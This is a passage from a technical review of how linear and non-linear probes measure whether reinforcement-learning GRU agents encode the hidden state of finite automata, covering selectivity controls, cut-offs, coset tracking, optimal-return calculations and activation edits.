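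Timing could also make probe scores misleading. In mod_11, the remainder after one symbol can only be 0 or 1, and near the end of an episode a capable agent steers toward 0. The agent sees how many steps remain, so a probe might beat the majority guess partly by reading the time from the network's features. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a probe could score well by detecting an internal state's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among internal states from the same position. A similar control for the automata would shuffle the true automaton states among the same steps of equally long episodes. A probe trained on these shuffled labels could still learn which automaton states are common at each step, but not how to tell them apart at that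 step. Its score would show how much timing alone can explain.

Researchers disagree about what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the task artificial and rather trivial. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always gets the same label, so the ideal probe only memorizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on the control task comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's own results give some reason to doubt it, because selectivity depended on the network as well as the probe. The same kind of linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would make the random labels easier to memorize.

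The selectivity check has limited use for perception gaps. Memorization can make a state look more readable than it is, so selectivity matters when Allchin reports that a probe has found the state. The evidence for a perception gap is a low score, and low selectivity would give no reason to think the true score is higher.

A probe can find the state in a network's activations even if training did not put it there. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained image classifier and found that its random layers reduced the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on a partly untrained language network identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. An untrained GRU also retains some information about recent symbols, which may be enough to reveal the state in tasks such as mod_2. Comparing probe accuracy on the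 trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture would show how much training added.

### Two cut-offs

Recovery varies continuously, so identifying a perception gap requires a cut-off. Allchin uses one cut-off for the 153 random automata and another for the fifteen curated tasks.

Allchin averages recovery on each random automaton over five training runs with different seeds. A mean below 0.5 counts as a perception gap. If the mean is 0.5 or higher but the normalized return (the agent's success rate divided by the best achievable rate) is below 0.85, the automaton has a planning gap, meaning that the state is readable but the agent falls well short of the optimum. The remaining automata count as solved. Under this rule, 106 automata have perception gaps.

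On the curated tasks, a probe gap below 0.15 counts as a perception gap. Among tasks on which the agent does badly, this cut-off separates those where the state is missing from those where it is readable. The barcode checksum has a probe gap of 0.03, well below the cut-off, so its state counts as missing.

The two rules can classify the same agents differently. On mod_5, the probe gap of 0.24 is above 0.15, so the agents do not have a perception gap under the curated rule, but their recovery of 0.48 is below 0.5, so they would have one under the rule for random automata. The rules are equivalent only when guessing the most frequent state is right 70% of the time, because a probe gap of 0.15 is then exactly half of the largest possible. When the states are visited more evenly, passing the rule for random automata takes a larger probe gap than passing the curated rule. When one state takes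 up 90% of the steps, even a perfect probe has a probe gap of only 0.10, so the agents would be wrongly classified as having a perception gap under the curated rule.

A task close to a cut-off can also be classified differently from one set of runs to the next. When Allchin repeated the mod_5 experiment with three seeds, the mean probe gap was 0.17, barely above the curated cut-off, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.16. So "mod_5 has a perception gap" describes an average, and some of the agents encode far more of the state than others.

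Most of the random automata are less sensitive to the choice of recovery cut-off. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the number of perception gaps from 86 to 116, which changes the classification of 30 automata. The other 123 keep the same status throughout that range.

### Earlier read-outs of automata and game boards

Alain and Bengio developed their probes to study image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers, with almost no increases along the way. Training pushed only the final layer to make the categories linearly separable, but they also became gradually more separable through the earlier layers.

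Researchers have looked for automata inside recurrent networks since at least the early 1990s, when they were extracting grammar rules from trained networks. Many later methods grouped similar memory vectors and treated each group as a state. The closest precedent for Allchin's probe is *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019). It started with the correct automaton already known and tested whether a decoder could translate the network's memory into that automaton's states.

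Michalenko and colleagues generated about 500 regular languages, the kind that finite automata recognize, and trained a recurrent network on each. The networks learned from strings labeled as belonging to the language or not. Each label supplied one bit, as the reward does for Allchin's agents, but the networks only had to classify strings, not choose symbols. The researchers compared each network with the smallest automaton that recognizes its language, which had up to 14 states.

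Linear decoders did as well as non-linear ones, but neither identified the exact states very accurately, and accuracy fell as the automata grew. Michalenko and colleagues then merged pairs of states, choosing the merger that most improved the decoder at each step. A few mergers were usually enough to reach 90% accuracy. In one six-state automaton, two states handled the same repeating pattern at different places in the string, and the network represented them as one.

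A network can therefore classify strings well without distinguishing every state of the automaton. So a recovery of, say, 0.4 with Allchin's probe might come from an agent that tracks a coarser version of the state or one that tracks the full state unreliably.

The other precedent is a language-model-style network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The board corresponds to the automaton's state because the moves so far determine it, but the network never receives it as input. As Allchin recounts, Li and colleagues (2023) and Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed that the network encodes the board in a form that a linear probe can read. They also showed that this encoding affects the network's predictions. Allchin tests whether the automaton agents' encoding has a similar effect by editing their activations. The Othello network was trained to predict a move at every step of a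 game, whereas Allchin's agents have to learn from a single reward at the end.

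## What a failed probe does and does not show

On 106 of the 153 random automata, the linear probe recovers less than half of what a perfect probe would, although the supervised capacity test shows that a GRU can represent the state. Allchin classes these cases as perception gaps, but a low score could have other causes. The network might store the state in a form that a linear probe can't decode, or it might track a coarser version of the state. The agent's behavior could distort the score, and the cut-off could be too strict. The probe could test for distinctions that the agent never needs.

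To check some of these possibilities, Allchin repeated the measurement with a non-linear probe, with episodes of random play, and with both together.

| Probe | Episodes | Perception gaps | How many of the original 106 remain | New gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | agent's own play | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| One hidden layer | agent's own play | 103 | 103 | 0 |
| Linear | random play | 112 | 102 | 10 |
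| One hidden layer | random play | 109 | 100 | 9 |

### Non-linear codes

A linear probe can miss information that depends on a combination of features. Suppose a parity agent counted the 1s it chose separately from the 1s the environment drew, and stored a 1 for each count that was even and a −1 for each that was odd. The total count would then be even when the two stored numbers match and odd when they differ. A linear classifier only adds up weighted features, so it can't test whether two of them match, and with the usual fitting procedure it would perform at chance. A probe with a hidden layer could compare the two numbers and read the state perfectly.

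When Allchin used a probe with one hidden layer, 103 of the 106 gaps remained and no new ones appeared. Recovery of the barcode checksum, the clearest perception gap among the curated tasks, also stayed at chance. The stronger probe raised recovery to at least 0.5 on the other three automata, although its hidden layer may have done some of the computation itself.

The agent's design also gives some reason to expect a linear code, because the probe reads the same features that the agent's final layer uses to choose a symbol. If that layer is linear, as is usual, the agent can use the state only to the extent that a linear function of the features captures it. The agent with two tallies would have to combine them before its last turn to choose correctly. But it could keep them separate until then, and most of the steps in the probe's data come before the last turn.

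The result from the hidden-layer probe does not rule out every non-linear code. Fitting this kind of probe is not a convex problem, so the fit may be bad. Allchin recorded 60 to 150 episodes at each of the three lengths, which leaves roughly 4,700 to 11,800 steps for fitting. A probe might need more examples than that to learn a complicated code.

A study of a language-model agent seems to show how much a linear probe can miss. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, could find its way to a goal on square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, so the model did not have to remember or infer anything hidden.

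Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one cell. The probe predicted whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or was padding added to bring smaller grids up to full size. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units identified about 70% of the cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues concluded that the model encodes its surroundings non-linearly.

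The decoded map was coarse but somewhat related to the agent's behavior. The stronger probe often labeled several neighboring cells as the goal, though its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the true goal. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because more than one move is often optimal on an open grid.

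The comparison between the two probes is less informative than it looks. For an activation vector $h$ and a cell at $(x, y)$, the linear probe's score for each label $c$ has the form

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + a_c x + b_c y + d_c.$$

The linear probe computes a cell's "goal" score by adding a contribution from the activations to one from the cell's coordinates. The difference between two cells' scores therefore depends only on their coordinates, and stays the same wherever the goal is. Even if the activations encoded the goal's row and column in perfectly linear form, this probe could not identify the right cell, because that requires comparing the activations with the coordinates. The probe's low score may come largely from the experiment's design.

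Another measurement from the same study supports this reading. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's distance to the goal using only the activations. Before the model reasoned, the non-linear probe had a lower average error than the linear probe (3.16 steps against 3.40), but the linear probe explained slightly more of the variation in distance (42% against 40%). Allchin's probes likewise predict the state directly from the features, so they do not share the map probe's limitation.

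A probe's result can also depend on when the experimenter takes the reading. In the grid study, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% once the model had finished reasoning, perhaps because the model had moved on to choosing its next step. Timing is less of a concern for Allchin's GRUs, because the probe reads them at every step.

### How an agent's own play can flatter a probe

Because the probe learns from the agent's own episodes, an agent that favors some states can make its network look better than it is.

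In the earlier five-state example, the agent spent 90% of its steps in states A and B, and a probe that predicted only those two states had a recovery of 0.75. The probe could reach that score even if the network's features distinguished only between A and "not A", because most of the steps outside A were in B. Under random play that visits the five states equally often, the same features let the probe identify every step in A but only a quarter of the others, for an accuracy of 40% and a recovery of 0.25. The same network's recovery therefore falls from well above the 0.5 cut-off to well below it.

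To remove this effect, Allchin froze the trained networks, fed them strings of uniformly random symbols, and fitted new probes. The number of perception gaps rose from 106 to 112, as ten automata became gaps and four stopped being gaps. Allchin's explanation for the ten new gaps is that the agents' habits had inflated the original probes' accuracy. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the problem was mostly that they visited some states far more often than others.

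The partial scores on the mod_k counters also fell. On mod_5, recovery dropped from 0.48 on the agents' own play to 0.26 on random play, so nearly half of the apparent recovery depended on which remainders the agents visited. Recovery of the checksum stayed at chance.

Random play also has a drawback, because it presents strings that the agent might rarely produce. A network could track the state on familiar strings but fail to track it on these. However, the environment already draws about half of the symbols at random during training, so the strings in random play differ only moderately from those in training. Random play is the better basis for judging what the network can track, and it yields slightly more perception gaps.

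### The choice of cut-off

The choice of recovery cut-off affects the results about equally on random play and on the agents' own play. Moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 reclassifies 29 automata on random play and 30 on the agents' own.

| Recovery below | Gaps on the agents' own play | Gaps on random play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86 | 96 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 112 |
| 0.6 | 112 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 116 | 125 |

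Only 13 automata have a mean recovery between 0.4 and 0.6 on the agents' own play, the range where a small change in the cut-off would matter most. About four-fifths of the 106 gaps would still count as gaps even at the lenient cut-off of 0.3. Random play gives more gaps than the agents' own play at every cut-off.

### Distinctions the agent may not need

Allchin generated the random automata without simplifying them, so some have more states than their task requires. In 26 of them, some states can't be reached from the start. These states never occur in an episode, so they can't affect the probe. Ten automata have duplicate reachable states, meaning that exactly the same continuations lead to acceptance from each. A network could treat two duplicates as one state without doing worse at the task, but its probe score would be lower. Three automata have both kinds of surplus state, so the total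 with either kind is 33.

Some distinctions between states affect whether a string is accepted but not how the agent should play. To test whether these distinctions were causing low probe scores, Allchin used the exact solution of each task. For every state and number of steps remaining, this solution gives the best achievable chance of success and the symbols that achieve it. Allchin merged states that matched on both at every number of steps remaining, then scored the probes again on the merged states.

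The merging changed no automaton's category, so the same 106 had perception gaps. However, it reduced the number of states in only 28 automata. The other 125 had no states to merge, so their categories could not have changed.

The merging is also conservative, because it keeps many distinctions that an agent could ignore. Suppose three steps remain in ends_with_1000. If the last symbol was a 1, the agent can still win, with a probability of at most 0.75³, or about 0.42. If the last symbol was a 0, it can't win. The merging keeps these states apart because their values differ. But picking 0 is optimal in both, and the agent can do that without tracking the state.

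An agent can treat two states alike if they share one good action at each point. Allchin's rule is stricter, requiring them to share every optimal action and have the same chance of success. The check therefore rules out one source of falsely low scores but does not show that the agent needs every remaining distinction.

### Tracking a coarser state

A low score may also come from an agent that tracks a coarser version of the state, as Michalenko and colleagues' recurrent networks did. A study of networks trained on mathematical groups uses cosets to explain more exactly how this can happen.

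For the remainders 0 to 8 under addition modulo 9, the set {0, 3, 6} is a subgroup, because adding any two of its members gives another member and each member has an inverse in the set. Adding 1 to every member gives {1, 4, 7}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5, 8}. These three sets are the cosets of the subgroup. They are the same size and together contain each remainder exactly once.

Cosets are useful for tracking because an update sends every member of a coset to the same next coset. Adding 5 to any member of {1, 4, 7}, for example, gives a member of {0, 3, 6}. A network can therefore compute the next coset without distinguishing among the members of the current one. It can do this indefinitely while representing only three cosets instead of nine remainders.

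In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks to report, after each input, the combined effect of a sequence of group operations. One of the groups was A4, the 12 rearrangements of four objects that take an even number of swaps. The identity and the three rearrangements that swap two pairs at once form a subgroup of four. Its cosets divide the 12 states into three classes of four.

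A four-layer transformer trained on A4 identified the correct class 99.96% of the time between positions 17 and 100, but the exact state only 24.98% of the time. A network that tracked the class and guessed among its four members would have about the same accuracy. The transformer's output probabilities were almost equal across the members of the class. Zhang and Li also fitted linear probes to the transformers' internal activity, which recovered the class but identified the exact member at close to chance.

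The same architecture reached 99.26% exact accuracy on a counter modulo 8, so it could track eight states when the order of the inputs did not matter. On A4, each input moves the class forward by 0, 1 or 2 places modulo 3, so the class depends only on how often each input occurred. The full state also depends on the order of the inputs. Shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the transformers' predictions at later positions, which suggests that the models relied on a kind of counting, much like the parity transformers of Liu and colleagues.

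A probe for the full state would give such a network a low score. If an automaton's $n$ states are equally common and the network distinguishes $c$ classes, the best guess in each class is one of its members. The probe is then right a fraction $c/n$ of the time, and

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c/n - 1/n}{1 - 1/n} = \frac{c-1}{n-1}.$$

For the A4 transformer, this gives 2/11, or about 0.18. Under Allchin's rule for random automata, a network that tracked three classes almost perfectly would count as having failed to recover the state. The label would be correct, since the network can't identify the full state, but it would omit how much the network did track.

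Recurrent networks are closer to Allchin's agents, and they went through similar stages during training. Zhang and Li trained LSTMs and GRUs on A5, the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. In the settings that led to success, all three LSTMs and all three GRUs went through a stage in which they tracked 20 classes of three states each. Each class specifies the positions of two objects and leaves three possible arrangements of the rest. Exact accuracy at this stage was about one third, and a probe for the full state would have had a recovery of about 0.32. All six networks later tracked the full state almost exactly, although one LSTM then lost this ability.

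The networks' errors support this interpretation. When a network named the wrong state during these stages, the state it named was still in the right class about 97% of the time on average. In the GRUs, Zhang and Li also copied three directions of a 510-number memory vector from one sequence into another. Later predictions then followed the class of the sequence they had copied from in 90% to 98% of cases, so the GRUs were carrying the class forward and using it.

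Some networks stop at a coarse stage. On S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, one of three GRUs was still tracking classes of three states when training ended, with exact accuracy of 33%. At a higher learning rate, GRUs on A5 never entered a coset stage and ended with accuracy below 4%.

All of these networks received the correct state as a label at every position. The study shows that a GRU can learn a coarser state under those conditions, but it does not show that a GRU trained on reward alone would do so.

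### Coarse tracking on the counters

The mod_5 agents' recovery of 0.26 on random play is very close to the (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25 that a network would get by tracking two classes of remainders. The agents might, for instance, track only whether the remainder is 0, the accepting state.

That tracker would soon fail. If the remainder is 2, reading a 1 changes it to 0, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. If the remainder is 1, reading a 1 changes it to 3. A network that records only "not 0" doesn't distinguish these two cases, so it can't update its record correctly.

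The structure of the counters rules out every such scheme when k is an odd prime, though Allchin does not discuss this possibility. Suppose a network divides the remainders into classes and can always work out the next class from the current class and the symbol. In a permutation automaton, different states always have different successors on the same symbol. The remainders in a class therefore move to equally many different remainders, all within a single class, so a class can never lead to a smaller one. The counter can get from any remainder to any other, so all the classes must be the same size. Because k is prime, the network must either put all the remainders in one class or give each its own class.

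Partial recovery on mod_3, mod_5, mod_7 and mod_11 therefore can't come from a coarser state that the network tracks reliably. The same is true of any permutation automaton with a prime number of reachable states. Allchin's random automata have three to seven states, so among the permutation automata, only those with four or six reachable states might allow coarse tracking.

The argument applies only to exact tracking that depends on the state alone. A network could still track the remainder for a while and then lose it. If an agent tracked the mod_5 remainder perfectly for the first ten steps of each episode and guessed afterwards, its recovery would be about 0.27. An average near 0.26 could therefore come from several agents that each do this, or from one agent that tracks the remainder well and several that hardly track it.

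The mod_9 counter is different because nine is not prime. Its updates preserve the grouping of values into {0, 3, 6}, {1, 4, 7} and {2, 5, 8}, so an agent could track the remainder modulo 3 without tracking the exact value. Such an agent would have a recovery of 0.25 on random play. The mod_9 agents reached 0.75 of the best achievable success rate, compared with 0.65 for the mod_7 agents, but the results vary too much between seeds for this difference to be strong evidence. A direct test would check whether the probe's wrong answers on mod_9 usually have the right remainder modulo 3.

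A network could also track the checksum coarsely, by recording only whether the running total is odd or even. With 20 equally common states, that alone would give a probe gap of 0.05. The agents' gap was 0.03, so there is little sign that they did even this.

### What "not recovered" means

Allchin defines a recovered state as one that is "linearly recoverable from the policy's features, and nothing more". The additional checks also use a probe with one hidden layer and strings from random play. The three alternative read-outs remove three, four and six of the original 106 gaps. Even if the removed gaps all belong to different automata, 93 gaps remain under every read-out.

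For those automata, there is strong evidence that the network does not hold the full state in a form its final layer could easily use. Both kinds of probe could have missed a more complicated encoding, and on some automata the network may track a coarser state. The result therefore shows that no tested read-out found the state at the chosen cut-off, not that the network contains no information about it.

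## Reading the probe together with reward

A probe can fail to find a state that the agent never needed, and it can find a needed state in an agent that still plays badly, so Allchin reads each probe score together with the agent's return. A raw success rate is a poor guide because its meaning depends on the task. Winning half of all episodes is no better than chance on parity but close to the best possible on the barcode checksum.

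### The best achievable return

Because the experimenter knows the automaton and the control probability, they can calculate the best achievable success rate exactly. The method is backward induction, which starts at the end of the episode and works toward the beginning. Let $V(q,r)$ be the probability of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps remaining, if the agent plays optimally. With no steps remaining, $V(q,0)$ is 1 if $q$ is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For longer horizons, let $p$ be the control probability and $s_a$ the state that the automaton enters from $q$ when it reads symbol $a$. Then

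$$V(q,r) = p\,\max_{a} V(s_a,\,r-1) \;+\; \frac{1-p}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{a} V(s_a,\,r-1).$$

The first term covers the steps the agent controls, where it picks the symbol that leads to the most valuable next state. The second term covers the environment's steps, where every symbol is equally likely, so it averages the values of the next states.

For parity, $V(\text{Even},0) = 1$ and $V(\text{Odd},0) = 0$. With one step remaining, one symbol leads to Even and the other to Odd, whichever state the automaton is in. The agent picks the right symbol if it has control, and a random draw is right half the time. With a control probability of 0.5, this gives

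$$V(\text{Even},1) = V(\text{Odd},1) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

With two steps remaining, both symbols lead to a state worth 0.75, so the maximum and the average are both 0.75. The same holds with more steps remaining, so the optimum is 0.75 at every episode length, and only the final step matters to optimal play.

Most tasks are less forgiving. In mod_3, the accepting state is remainder 0, and the recursion gives these values.

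| Steps remaining | From remainder 0 | From remainder 1 | From remainder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent at remainder 2 with one step left has already lost, because a 0 takes the automaton to remainder 1 and a 1 leaves it at 2. An agent at remainder 1 with two steps left should therefore pick a 1, which leads to remainder 0, rather than a 0, which leads to remainder 2. Over long episodes, all three values settle at about 0.69.

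An agent's normalized return is its success rate divided by $V(q_0,T)$. An optimal agent scores 1. An agent that picks symbols at random scores above 0, and this score, called the random-play value, varies widely between tasks.

| Task | Best success rate | Success rate of random play | Random-play value |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| mod_3 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| ends_with_101 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
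| ends_with_1000 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| mined_ean (barcode checksum) | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

As with parity, only the last step matters for the checksum. Some digit always brings the total to a multiple of 10, so an agent that controls the last step and knows the state always wins. A random last digit wins one time in ten, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

### A corrected claim about weak training

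Comparison with random play changed one of Allchin's main findings. The first version of the preprint described agents trained with A2C, the weaker algorithm, as earning reward without learning the state. Random play scores 0.67 on parity, so the A2C agents' normalized return of 0.66 was no better than random, though it looks like two-thirds of the way to the optimum. On mod_3, they scored 0.51 in the corresponding setting, against 0.48 for random play.

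The revised version reports that weakly trained agents earn no more reward than random play, while the probe stays at chance. These agents had learned neither to track the state nor to do the task. The original claim implied that they had found a way to do the task fairly well without tracking the state.

An agent can match random play's return without playing randomly. On parity, one that always picks 0 also wins half of its episodes, as does one that alternates between 0 and 1. If $c$ is the share of final turns on which the agent picks the right symbol, its success rate is $0.5c + 0.25$. Its normalized return $R$ therefore satisfies

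$$c = 1.5R - 0.5.$$

A return of 0.66 implies that the A2C agents were right on 49% of their final turns. The return would be the same if they had tracked the parity perfectly but ignored it, so the probe is needed to rule that out.

### Four combinations of return and recovery

Allchin's cut-offs for the 153 random automata, 0.5 for recovery and 0.85 for normalized return, give four possible results.

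| | State recovered | State not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Return of at least 0.85 | solved: 26 automata | perception gap with high return: 2 |
| Return below 0.85 | planning gap: 21 | perception gap with low return: 104 |

In this sample, a high return is a good sign that the agent encodes the state, since the probe recovered it on 26 of the 28 automata with high returns. A low return is harder to interpret, because the probe failed to recover the state on 104 of the 125 automata with low returns but recovered it on the other 21. Allchin deliberately included many automata of a kind expected to produce perception gaps, so these proportions would differ in a sample with another mix.

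The number of planning gaps depends heavily on the return cut-off. Of the 47 automata whose state the probe recovered, 15 have planning gaps at a cut-off of 0.80, 21 at 0.85 and 31 at 0.90. Allchin also tried a stricter measure that subtracts the success rate of random play,

$$\frac{\text{success rate} - \text{random}}{\text{best} - \text{random}},$$

so that random play scores 0 on every task. A parity agent with a normalized return of 0.85 wins about 64% of its episodes, which is only 55% of the way from random play to the optimum. With this measure and a cut-off of 0.85, the number of planning gaps rises to 34. The 106 perception gaps are unaffected, because their definition does not involve return.

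### Two failing agents

Agents fail for different reasons on two of the curated tasks. On the barcode checksum, the reward gap (1 minus the normalized return) is 0.82 and the probe gap is 0.03. On ends_with_1000, the reward gap is 0.59 and the probe gap is 0.62. The returns alone show only that the agents do badly on both tasks. The probe shows that the ends_with_1000 agents encode the state, while the checksum agents do not, although the larger capacity test showed that a GRU can represent the checksum's state. The first failure is a planning gap and the second a perception gap, so they call for different remedies.

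However, the two returns differ more than this comparison suggests. The checksum agents' normalized return is 0.18, exactly what random play earns. The ends_with_1000 agents earn about twice as much as random play, so their return alone shows that they learned something.

The agents on ends_with_1000 may not have learned much, since always picking 0 could account for most of their normalized return of 0.41. An agent that picks 0 on every turn needs the environment to supply the 1, which happens with probability 0.25, and each of the three 0s then comes up with probability 0.75. Its success rate is 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 0.11, which gives a normalized return of 0.33.

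The high probe gap is also easier to achieve on this task because the last four symbols determine the state, and a GRU may retain recent symbols without having learned that they matter. The result shows that the state is available in the network, but not that reward taught the agent to track it.

Agents fall visibly short of the optimum on nine of the curated tasks. On these tasks, the probe gap ranges from 0.03 on the checksum to 0.65 on ends_with_101. Allchin also calculated rank correlations across the curated suite, which measure how closely two orderings of the tasks agree, from −1 to 1. The correlation is −0.29 between the reward gap and the probe gap, and −0.25 between the probe gap and the fall in return on longer episodes. Allchin concludes that behavioral measures can't separate perception gaps from planning gaps.

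The correlations only weakly support that conclusion. With fifteen tasks, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.5 in absolute value to be distinguishable from chance, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. The largest possible probe gap also varies by task, which affects the ranking. Individual cases such as the checksum and ends_with_1000 are better evidence because they show directly that agents with poor returns can have very different probe scores.

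### When return can reveal memory

Return can show whether an agent tracks the hidden state only if tracking it increases return. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) used this as a test for choosing tasks in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. They call a task memory-improvable if agents given more information about the state score higher than agents given less, with other factors roughly equal.

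One example is a version of Battleship in which the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A second agent also sees a record of all earlier shots, as if it had a perfect memory. If the second agent scores higher, the difference is how much the first could gain by remembering.

On some widely used tasks, a higher score need not mean better memory. Tao and colleagues tested agents on simulated walking robots with part of the state hidden. On two of the tasks, recurrent agents that saw only positions outperformed memoryless agents that received the full state. Hidden state could not have limited the memoryless agents' scores, so something else must have. In other experiments, changing the width of the network or the number of copies of the environment running in parallel also changed the results.

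Allchin's suite contains both kinds of task. Parity is memory-improvable, because an agent without the state wins 50% of episodes and one with it can win 75%. The mod_2 task is not, because always picking 0 achieves the optimum. Neither is ends_with_1000, because the agent can play optimally from the number of steps remaining alone. A high return on either of these two tasks is no evidence that the agent tracks the state. All three tasks passed Allchin's entry test, which requires the optimum to exceed random play but doesn't compare it with the best play possible without memory.

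### What a successful agent must encode

Most agents that fail to encode the state of a random automaton also do badly at the task. Only 2 of the 106 agents with perception gaps reach a normalized return of 0.85. The median among all 106 is 0.48, which would be no better than random play on mod_3.

A theorem about more general agents helps explain why the combination is rare. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to perform well in several "domains", versions of an environment in which the same actions have different effects. The agent sees its current situation and its goal, but has to infer the domain from experience. Earlier theorems, including one by Richens and colleagues, covered agents that receive the task or domain as an input.

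Suppose an agent playing well in either of two domains reaches the same observed situation, where the actions that are good in one domain are bad in the other. Yamin and colleagues proved that an agent close enough to optimal in both must have different memories in the two domains when it reaches that situation. The policy chooses its action from the memory and the goal alone. If the memories had the same distribution in both domains, the actions would too, and the agent would often choose badly in at least one.

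The theorem also sets a minimum on the difference. It uses total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For domains 1 and 2, the distance is at least $1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2$, where

$$\eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is an upper bound on the agent's shortfall from the optimum, $\rho$ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the shared situation, $\gamma^{t_i}$ is the discount on rewards by the time the agent gets there, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the reward lost by taking a wrong action. Suppose the agent always reaches the situation, the discount $\gamma^{t_i}$ is 0.9, a wrong action loses 0.5 and the agent is within 0.045 of the optimum. Each $\eta_i$ is then 0.1, so the distance is at least 0.8. If the two domains were equally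 common, the best possible classifier could identify the domain from the agent's memory at least 90% of the time.

Yamin and colleagues illustrated the theorem with ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent's input shows whether its goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm, but in half the cases the controls for up and down are swapped. A memoryless agent can succeed at most half the time, and the one they trained succeeded 19% of the time, often remaining at the fork until the episode ended. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes.

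A linear probe then predicted the domain from each agent's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, its accuracy was 0.48, or chance, for every agent, because nothing in the corridor reveals whether the controls are swapped. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, accuracy rose to between 0.97 and 1.00 for the agents with memory but stayed at chance, 0.50, for the memoryless one.

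The experiment is better seen as an illustration of the bound than as a test of it. The theorem compares the agent with an optimal agent that already knows the domain. No agent can know the domain when it first reaches ForkWorld's fork, so none can perform close enough to that optimum for the theorem to apply. Allchin's tasks don't have this difficulty, because the symbols already seen always determine the state.

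Yamin and colleagues study a hidden domain that stays fixed throughout an episode, whereas an automaton's state changes at every step. Their reasoning still applies to the final turn in parity, where the correct pick is 0 in Even and 1 in Odd. By the formula for $c$, an agent with a normalized return of 0.85 picks correctly on 77.5% of its final turns. Its pick therefore identifies the parity with the same accuracy, so a network that earns a high return on parity must contain some information about the state at that point. On mod_2, 0 is correct in both states, so the argument doesn't show that the agent remembers the state.

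Even on parity, the argument would not guarantee a high probe score. It applies only to moments when different states require different actions, whereas the probe score is an average over every step of the episode. It also shows only that the memories must differ, not that a linear classifier can tell them apart.

A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues has a stronger assumption and a stronger conclusion. It involves a varied set of extra goals that each depend on what happens one step ahead. If the agent's memory is enough to predict how well each action would serve each goal, some decoder can approximately recover the effects of the agent's actions from that memory. In ForkWorld, a decoder predicting the next position at the fork from a GRU's memory was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most frequent position.

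Allchin's agents have only one goal, to finish in an accepting state. They have no incentive to preserve distinctions that matter only for other goals, so there is no reason to expect the second theorem's assumption to hold for them.

### Whether the agent uses the decoded state

A probe can decode information that has no effect on the agent's choices. Allchin edits the network's activations to test whether the decoded state affects those choices.

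1. The experimenter takes the network's features at one step of an episode.
2. They shift the features in the direction that the probe associates with a different state.
3. They check whether the greedy action (the symbol the policy ranks highest) changes to the one that the transition function predicts for the new state.
4. They repeat the test with a shift of the same size in a random direction.

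On the final turn of a parity episode, for example, shifting the features from Even toward Odd should change the agent's pick from 0 to 1. The random shift shows how often any disturbance of that size would cause the predicted change.

If the layer that chooses the symbol is linear, its preference for 1 over 0 has the form $u \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the feature vector. Adding a shift $\alpha d$ changes the preference by

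$$\alpha\,(u \cdot d).$$

When $u$ and $d$ are at right angles, this change is zero. A probe may then read the state perfectly along $d$ even though the edit does not change the agent's choice.

Allchin tested seven policies that had learned to encode the state through an auxiliary loss. Edits toward a different state produced the predicted action at rates of 0.32 to 0.68, compared with 0.00 to 0.21 for random shifts, so these policies were using the state they encoded, at least in part. The result does not show how agents trained on reward alone use a state they have learned, because these policies learned it from the auxiliary loss.

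The results on ends_with_101, which has a planning gap, were less consistent. Across five training seeds, the rate ranged from 0.04 to 0.47 for edits toward a different state and from 0.04 to 0.07 for random shifts. The decoded state had almost no measurable effect in at least one agent and a substantial effect in another, though both were trained the same way on the same task.

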